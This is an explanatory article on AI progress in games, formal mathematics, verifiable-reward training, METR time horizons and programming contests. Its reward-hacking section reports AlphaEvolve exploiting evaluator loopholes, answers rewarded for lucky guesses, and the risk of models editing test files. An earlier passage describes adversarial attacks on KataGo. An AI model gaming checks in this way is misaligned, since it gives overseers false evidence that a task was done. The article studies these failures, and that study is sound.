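All three attackers used some form of the ring. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, but the programs did not learn the general idea from the examples. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones. An attacker using it won 91% of games against a version from December 2023 that examined 512 positions per move, which is still enough for superhuman play.

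The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the program from the nine-round training in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. Stopping a known attack takes little computation, and Tseng and colleagues think a program might become fully secure if it could train against enough different attacks. But finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster search method, MADRID, which looks for situations that expose a program's weaknesses without training an attacker.

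People cannot rely much on finding these flaws. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before their program did. How much such a flaw matters also depends on the job. A program that proves theorems can do great work despite a rare blind spot, but if a program guards a computer network, attackers will look for the blind spot and use it every time.

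### What people learned from the machines

Go players got better after AlphaGo. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used the Go program KataGo to judge 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, looking at the first 60 moves of each game. If KataGo gave its own choice a 55% chance of winning and the player's move 52%, the move scored 97 out of 100. Scores changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

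After AlphaGo, players also left familiar sequences earlier in the game. The first move outside those sequences had scored about 0.6 points worse than other moves before AlphaGo, but scored only about 0.1 points worse afterwards, even though the other moves had improved too.

Some of the improvement came from copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that people's moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017. But memorising good moves can't fully explain the improvement. Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement when they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's, and also after move 20, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before.

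The timing alone does not prove that AI caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes more direct evidence. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly fights in different parts of the board affect one another. Professionals now keep more of these fights unresolved at once, as strong programs do, but this change began around 2008, well before AlphaGo. Humans still make more errors as the fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates stay low.

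The effect is smaller in chess. Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million moves by elite players and found steady improvement over four decades, but no clear extra gain among the best players from the neural-network programs of the late 2010s. Those players had already been training with superhuman programs for years.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people concepts that AlphaZero used and humans did not. They looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that distinguished lines of play its search selected from lines it rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improve, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

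Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new puzzles. They solved 13 of 52 before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. All four improved, one from 0 out of 12 to 5. But a puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. The study also had no comparison group, and the lesson may just have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

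For a while after people could no longer beat the best chess programs alone, they could still contribute by working with them. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which both players may consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. By then, according to Bilalić and colleagues, top players had been unable to beat the best programs on an ordinary PC for several years. The amateurs may have helped by choosing between programs that disagreed. One tournament can't show how large the human contribution was or exactly when it disappeared. As programs improved, they made fewer mistakes for a person to correct, and today a human partner who overruled one would usually make its play worse.

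### How much more skill is worth

Chess also limits how far a program can outscore a strong opponent, however intelligent it is. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and results are consistent with this. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (Qi, 2026) gives draw rates of up to 65–75% for elite players and 95% for top programs. If two programs draw 95% of their games and one of them wins all the rest, it scores 52.5%, a lead of about 17 Elo points. A perfect player might do little better than that against today's best programs.

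Elite humans are still well short of perfect play. They often agree to a draw or repeat moves because it is safe, but they would lose to a top program. Programs have closed most of the gap between the best human and perfect play.

How far extra skill can improve a player's results depends on the rules. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) reports that when AlphaZero played itself 10,000 times under each of several altered versions of chess, the share of draws differed between versions. Go usually has no draws because the scoring includes a half point, so a stronger player can keep turning extra skill into wins, as AlphaGo Zero did against AlphaGo Master.

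Work outside games varies in the same way. Once a program adds up a company's accounts correctly, a more intelligent one can't produce a better total. When two firms bid for a contract, a slightly better estimate of the costs can win the whole job. A bank that finds a flaw in its software an hour before a thief does may save millions that it would have lost by finding it an hour later.

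## Using the same training method where answers can be checked

AlphaZero's training depended on the rules of the game, which determined who had won. In some other fields, an automatic checker can judge the results, such as Lean for mathematical proofs or a test suite for code. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve around automatic checkers, and AI companies now use such checkers to train ordinary language models.

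### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which treats proving a theorem in Lean as a one-player game. A position lists the assumptions, the facts proved so far and what is left to prove. A move is a "tactic", a short command such as one to simplify an expression. Lean carries out the command and returns the new position, or an error if the step is invalid. The game ends when nothing is left to prove or time runs out.

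The program loses one point for each tactic it uses, so training favours short proofs. Some tactics split a goal into parts that each need their own proof, and then only the part with the longest proof counts. If one part takes 4 more tactics and the other takes 9, the program loses 9 points for them, not 13. This encourages it to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

As in AlphaZero, a neural network suggests moves and estimates the outcome, and a tree search uses both. Here the moves are tactics, and the estimate is the number of steps still needed to finish the proof. A tactic can be almost any line of text, so the program cannot list them all. Instead, the network proposes a sample of tactics, and the search samples more along important branches.

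AlphaProof needed a huge supply of problems because every theorem is a new starting position, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. The team used a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into about 80 million Lean statements. Many translations of a problem could be wrong without doing much harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof could practise trying to prove or disprove.

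Before reinforcement learning, the network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs. The reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips running for 20 days.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof does extra training after it receives the problem. A language model writes many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on those before returning to the original. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, it solved 33.2% with two minutes on one chip per problem. With the extra training, it solved 58.3%, using an average of 500 chip-days per problem, or about 360,000 times as much computation.

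At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days, far longer than contestants get. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a language model supplied hundreds of guesses for AlphaProof to test. A separate program solved the geometry problem. Together the two programs scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof showed that the training method used for games could work in mathematics, but it was not yet superhuman.

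### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, list what the user supplies: a description of the problem, a working program to start from, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and gives it a score. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks some earlier programs, mostly good ones, from a database.
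2. It shows them and their scores to a language model, which proposes changes.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The new program goes into the database with its score.

Unlike AlphaProof, AlphaEvolve does not train its language model. Its programs improve because it stores earlier ones in a database and builds new ones from the best of them. To save computation, the evaluator can start with easy tests and drop programs that fail them.

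AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications. A 1969 method by the mathematician Volker Strassen takes 49, and for 56 years nobody found a better one for ordinary numbers that also extended to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48, using complex numbers. That saves only 2%, but the saving compounds when larger matrices are repeatedly divided into blocks and the method is applied at each level. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it saves about 10% of the multiplications.

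The evaluator can also be a simulator. Google gave AlphaEvolve a simulation of its data centres, based on records of past work, and asked for a better rule for assigning jobs to machines. On average, the new rule recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise have stood idle. Novikov and colleagues measured this after Google put the rule into use, and the measurements matched the simulation.

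Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Human advice made a big difference. In one problem about small sets of points, AlphaEvolve kept finding poor constructions until the team told it that a much better one was possible, but not how to find it. It then immediately found better ones, and eventually matched the known result. The team concluded that the system was good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, but was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

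Before AlphaEvolve can search for solutions, someone has to express what they want as a number. Setting up a problem usually took this team a few hours at most, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve, found that other experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would steer it towards valid solutions.

### Training language models on checkable answers

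In the older way of training a language model by reinforcement learning, people compare answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the reward. The model can then learn to produce answers that the second network overrates. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends using a checking program instead wherever possible. Such a program gives the same answer the same score every time, takes almost no compute to run, and isn't affected by flattery. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the areas where this works: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with a database of answers, and games.

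*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic method. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A program checks only the answer, not the reasoning, and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text that scored 1.

In a popular version, the model attempts each problem several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the average. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average score is 0.25, so the success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below it. Training then makes the successful text more likely and the rest less likely. If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

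A network with random settings would practically never write a working program, so it would never earn its first reward, whereas in Go somebody wins even when both players move at random. Language models have some chance of success from the start because they have already learned from human text, but on hard problems that chance can still be tiny. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the main difficulty as finding rare successes among a vast number of possible answers.

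### Models that set their own tasks

A fixed collection of problems becomes less useful as a model improves, because it contains more problems that the model always gets right. AlphaZero avoided this by playing against itself, so its opponent got stronger too. Some researchers now have a language model write its own problems.

In Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, one model plays two roles.

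As the proposer, the model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the correct output. As the solver, the model sees two of these three items and must work out the third. The solver earns a reward of 1 for a right answer. The proposer earns nothing if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise earns 1 minus the solver's success rate. A task that the solver gets right a quarter of the time earns the proposer 0.75, while one it gets right nine times out of ten earns 0.1. The proposer therefore learns to set problems that are hard but possible for the solver.

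Two small models trained this way improved by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points on mathematics tests, although they had practised only on code. Models trained on code problems chosen by people gained 0.65 points on those tests. This is some evidence that skill transfers from code to mathematics, and AlphaZero never showed transfer. "Zero" means only that people supplied no practice problems, since both models had already learned from a great deal of human text.

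Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, object that a model can't learn much about the world this way. A person with access only to the programming language Python could learn everything about Python, but not what large real programs contain. So they gave their model real software. The model planted a bug and weakened the tests that would have caught it, then switched roles and tried to fix the bug, with the removed tests as its only description of the problem. Failed fixes became new, more complicated bugs. The model's scores rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, two sets of real bug reports. It also did better than the same model trained on bug descriptions and tests from people.

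Later work found smaller gains. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a different model, whose score on SWE-bench Pro rose only from 27.7% to 29.1%. Out of 63 self-made tasks, the model failed all four attempts on 47 and succeeded in all four on 3, so it could learn nothing from about 79% of them. When a stronger model demonstrated solutions to some of the tasks, the score rose to 31.7%, still well below the stronger model's 38.5%. These are small models, far from the best of 2026, but neither study shows a climb like AlphaZero's from random play to beyond the best humans.

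### The arithmetic of repeated trials

A checker also makes a weak model more useful, because the model can keep trying. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 5,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one success is about 99.3%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and more attempts won't help if the model misunderstands the problem in the same way every time.

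The user also has to recognise the right answer. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also passes 1% of wrong ones. Out of 5,000 attempts, about 5 are right and 4,995 are wrong, and the checker accepts about 50 of the wrong ones. Only 5 of the 55 accepted answers, or about 9%, are right. If p is the chance of a right answer and f is the share of wrong answers that pass, the share of accepted answers that are right is

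p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

With p at 0.1%, the result depends heavily on the checker:

| Wrong answers that pass | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

Making more attempts does not change the share of accepted answers that are right, because ten times as many attempts produce ten times as many right answers and ten times as many wrong ones that pass. A better model does raise that share. If p rises to 1%, half the accepted answers are right even with the worst checker in the table. But that checker would be poor for training the model to reach that level, since before p rises it would reward about ten wrong answers for every right one.

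### Reward hacking

Training and search both favour whatever the checker accepts, including answers that exploit its mistakes. Satisfying the checker without doing the task is called reward hacking. Georgiev and colleagues saw this in AlphaEvolve. Some problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator tested it only at selected points, so a function could pass while dropping below zero between them. AlphaEvolve found such loopholes, and the team had to design stricter evaluators.

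Yue and colleagues measured a milder version of the problem. They took questions from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, that a model got right less than 5% of the time, and read the reasoning behind the right answers. The model trained by reinforcement learning answered six of these questions correctly, but for two of them, none of its right answers came from correct reasoning. The untrained model also got some answers right by luck, so the training may not have caused this. But training that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound solution.

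Developers can close some loopholes in advance. Wei and colleagues restored the original test files before scoring each repair, in case the model had edited them. They also deleted the software's change history, where the model could have looked up the correct code. Lean is much harder to exploit. AlphaProof uses a placeholder for unfinished parts while it searches, but Lean's core program checks the complete proof at the end. However, Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended, so it would accept a valid proof of a mistranslated problem.

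### New ability or more reliable ability?

AlphaZero began with random moves, so its skill clearly came from training. But researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what a language model has already learned from text.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training, counting a problem as solved if any of a set number of attempts succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on every test when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, an original model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. They concluded that training made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but made some other solutions harder to reach.

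For example, suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Training raises the chance to 50% on 60 of them and cuts it to zero on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves about 30 and the original about 1. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solves about 60 and the original about 92.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can create new abilities by making a model better at small steps that it then combines. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will solve the whole problem 36% of the time. That is a new ability for anyone who can't make a million attempts, though someone could still call it a more reliable version of an old one. *Curriculum Reinforcement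 Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that training can take a model beyond its original limits, if the tasks come in a suitable order.

Help from a stronger model is less controversial. Yue and colleagues found that a model can learn new kinds of reasoning from a stronger model's answers. This fits what Liang and colleagues saw in software, where a model briefly trained on a stronger model's repairs began to solve three of five tasks it had always failed, though not on every attempt.

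The 2026 papers weaken the claim that reinforcement learning can never give a model new abilities, but they do not show how much it adds in the largest models. The answer matters less for whether AI can outperform people. In 2026, AI solved famous open problems whose solutions were not in any human text, so models can go beyond what people have written, whether training created the ability or made a very rare success common.

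### Which fields meet the conditions?

Contest programming is similar to Go. In some contests, each program gets a score and the contestant can keep improving it. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* describes an agent that finished 21st among more than 1,000 people in a four-hour contest in May 2025. It could revise its program about 100 times, while a person might do so a dozen times. It did worse in two-week contests, where people had time to experiment and think.

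Ordinary software also has tests, but they rarely cover everything its users want. A hacker can easily practise on a copy of a program, but the copy may differ from the real target, and a failed attack on the target may alert its owner. Each trial in laboratory biology takes materials and time. Novikov and colleagues excluded tasks that need manual experiments from AlphaEvolve's scope because those tasks lack an automatic evaluator.

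Research strategy is the hardest case for this method. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, host Dwarkesh Patel points out that a test for AI and a training environment are basically the same thing, so skills that are hard to test are also hard to train. His example is group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, which grew out of Évariste Galois's work in the early nineteenth century. The academy in Paris rejected Galois's papers, and the value of his ideas took about a hundred years to become clear. A model trained on the academy's verdict would have learned to avoid those ideas.

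The table gives a rough judgement of how well each field meets four of the conditions that made AlphaZero's training possible.

| Field | Clear success test | Cheap trials | Faithful simulator | Fast feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contest programming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary software | Partly: tests miss some of what users want | Yes | Partly: code runs as usual, but real users are missing | Partly: fast for tests, slow for upkeep |
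| Hacking | Mostly: an exploit works or fails | Yes on a copy, no on a live target | Partly: the target may differ from the copy | Yes on a copy |
| Formal proof | Yes, if the statement is right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory biology | Partly: results can be noisy | No | Partly, for a few narrow questions | No: often days to months |
| Research strategy | No | No | No | No: years or decades |

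## Programming: contests, long tasks and whole codebases

Automatic tests cover some kinds of programming better than others. In a contest, they determine the whole result. On a longer task, they can cover most of what somebody asked for. In a large program that people will maintain for years, they leave out a lot of what matters, such as whether the next programmer will understand the code.

### Contests

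AtCoder, which runs programming contests in Japan, brings together some of the world's best competitors each year for its World Tour Finals. In the heuristic division, everyone works on one open-ended problem with no known best answer, such as planning a factory's production, and the highest score wins. In the algorithm division, contestants write programs that must quickly find exact answers to mathematical problems.

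In 2025 OpenAI entered a model in the heuristic division. It worked alone for ten hours under the same conditions as the 12 finalists and led for most of that time. Then Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it and finished with a score about 9.5% higher. The model came second, ahead of the other 11 finalists. OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

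In December 2025, an agent from Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests, beating all 804 human participants. Sakana's agent had finished 21st in another four-hour contest that May. The problem in December was to plan the purchase of machines that make apples, machines that build those machines, and so on, over 500 steps. The agent wrote many programs in parallel, tested them, summarised what had worked and used the summary to write the next batch. It called two commercial language models 4,773 times in four hours, and the whole effort cost about $1,300.

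The winning program made large changes to a plan all at once, which helped it move on from plans that no small change could improve. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem and ranks 24th in the world, had expected language models to find it difficult. After reading the agent's logs, he still thought people reasoned more accurately, but they could not try nearly as many ideas. Despite this win, the agent's rating across all its contests would have placed it only 66th among active users.

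OpenAI's system won both divisions of the World Tour Finals in July 2026. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem they thought would favour people, but the system won easily. Dębiak guessed that the finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

The algorithm division lasted seven hours and had five problems, A to E. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes a slower win than OpenAI had expected. The system solved A, B and C quickly, but after two hours it had failed several times at D and E. No finalist had solved more than one problem by then. The system solved D after about three hours and E later, and finished with 8,300 points to the best human's 4,300. The finalists found different problems hard. None of them solved E or C, which the system had solved quickly, but at least one solved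 D.

The system had no internet access. It combined a model about as strong as GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released that week, with a small program that let the model use more computation during the contest. Borys Minaiev, a former world champion who works at OpenAI, said that six months earlier the company's models could not have solved most of the problems.

These results show that AI outperforms the best individual humans at this kind of contest, with a time limit of seven hours in one division and two days in the other. The time limits favor AI, because it can write and test a program much faster than a person can type one.

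### Measuring longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a way to measure longer work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. One task that takes a specialist about 8 hours is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics chip, according to a review of the paper on emptysqua.re. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. In a simple form, the curve is

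chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time people needed, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the agent's time horizon. The horizon is measured in human time, and the agent may finish much sooner.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. For an 80% chance of success, its horizon was only 25 minutes. Those two numbers give a β of about 0.81. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete 26% of 8-hour tasks and would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of 30 seconds or less.

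In 2019, GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds. By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the horizon was growing tenfold a year, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a large share of computing spending.

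By November 2026 that slowdown had not happened. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year. The best public models reached a horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If growth continued at that rate, the horizon would reach a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, in nine or ten months.

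Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as professionals in software, machine learning or security who average about five years' experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are good programmers, but METR did not look for the best in the world.

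### How much the time horizon means

METR's graph of time horizons is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The graph alone can't support that conclusion, for several reasons.

The human times are uncertain, especially for long tasks. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and ignores those who failed. Counting the failures makes the tasks look harder and raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between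 two people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This could have made earlier progress look greater than it was, but it can't explain the growth in time horizons in 2026, which took place well above 30 minutes.

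*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's choice of curve produces the steady trend, because once you assume this curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost inevitably continue the line. METR also adds mainly models that it expects to set records, and developers are trying to improve at this kind of task. These are good reasons to distrust the exact doubling time. But the choice of curve doesn't affect which tasks agents complete, and current agents complete many that earlier ones could not.

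A 50% success rate is also too low for much work. If a company gives an agent ten jobs and five come back wrong, somebody has to find out which five. Without an automatic checker, reviewing the work may take a person as long as doing it. If the best models' success rates fell with task length as GPT-5's did, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would correspond to a horizon of about 5 hours at 80%.

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most jobs. To make the comparison fair, METR gives people and agents all the information they need in the instructions, whereas an employee relies on earlier conversations and knowledge of the code. METR therefore recommends thinking of a 2-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer 2 hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less time. The research group Epoch AI found that recent AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics,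 and warned that it may not have sped up as much in work whose answers are harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's tests of judgement, such as designing a useful new evaluation, also show weaker results than its coding tests.

### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares the benchmark trend with records of real work and argues that AI agents inside OpenAI and Google handle far shorter tasks than METR's graph suggests. Naam estimates that, on METR's scale, the best model in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with an 80% success rate. That is 133 times the task length estimated for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the length for Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

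OpenAI published its data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's curve offers a rough check on Naam's figures. Placing each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and drawing the curve through both points gives these horizons:

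| Chance of success | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16-minute figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes, though it comes from extending the curve far below its shortest tasks, which take about two hours. It also fits Naam's observation that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew slowly. The 50% horizon grew much faster, doubling about every five months. Agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable at fairly short ones.

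The METR side of Naam's comparison is weaker. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, rather than taking it from a METR measurement. METR measured up to 27 hours in November at a 50% success rate, and an 80% horizon has to be shorter. With the 5 hours estimated above, the gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's work would be about 25-fold at 80%. At 50%, where the data on both sides are more direct, it would be about 12-fold. When Naam uses the same model on both sides, the 80% gap falls from 133-fold to 33-fold for OpenAI, and to 41-fold for Google.

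Some of the remaining gap comes from how the companies count successes. In the figures above, OpenAI counts a task as a failure if a person stepped in, even if the agent might have finished alone. Staff may also assign tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. Other choices make the agents look better than they are. The Rundown AI noted that the success charts in OpenAI's September report left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention.

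How well AI agents do depends on the type of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models for users. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its latest model, likewise concludes that AI is automating parts of AI research while people remain involved.

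Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not mean an agent can do three days of an employee's work. But the internal data still show rapid improvement, since unaided success on 2–4 hour tasks doubled in seven months.

### Whole codebases

Engineers used AI agents to rewrite some very large programs in 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, converted Bun, a tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to another called Rust. Bun consisted of about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the conversion took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Claude therefore converted almost 49,000 lines of Zig a day, more than anyone could read carefully.

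GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with AI agents and a supporting team, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). The AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

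Rewriting an existing program suits AI better than designing a new one. The old program determines thousands of details of what the new one should do, and engineers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. A team that starts from a vague request has no old program to check against, and may learn only after months of use that it built the wrong thing. The comparison with human speed also rests on the engineer's estimate, since no second team did the same rewrite by hand.

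Code can pass every test and still be a poor addition to a project. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that human maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, the collection of real bug reports described earlier. They objected to poor code quality and changes that ignored the project's conventions. Untidy code matters more as a program grows, because every later change has to work with it.

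FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them, meaning accept them into the main version. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model in November. The score doesn't show how AI compares with people, because maintainers reject good programmers' work too. To compare them, human programmers would have to attempt the same tasks, and graders would have to judge all the changes without knowing who wrote them.

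### Do programmers get more done?

In METR's 2025 trial, the best-known test of AI's effect on programmers, experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools from early that year, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. The best models then had time horizons of one or two hours, so the result is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026.

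METR has since tried other methods. By February 2026, it was using records of people's sessions with coding agents to estimate how much time the agents saved (METR, 2026). In November it published a small trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which each participant had eight hours of working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a language model (trains it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

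Since every participant had an AI, the trial can't show how much faster they were than people without one. It also used a single task with an exact measure of success. But it does suggest that newer models made skilled people considerably faster than models from earlier the same year did. It is harder to establish whether that speeds up a whole laboratory, which METR examined separately in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

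Coding agents can also be expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of them a day. To justify that expense, the agents have to do far more than replace one programmer's typing.

### Which humans has AI beaten?

AI does better than typical professionals on self-contained tasks that tests can score, and it works faster. Whether it does better in ordinary jobs is less clear. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks covered more than programming, but they show that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer wants.

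AI has beaten the world's best individual programmers in the contests they take most seriously. Nobody has published a similar match on ordinary software, in which a leading engineer and an AI each spend a month on the same product and independent maintainers judge the results. No contest measures how well someone knows what to build or foresees the problems a design will cause years later, which is part of what makes the best engineers valuable.

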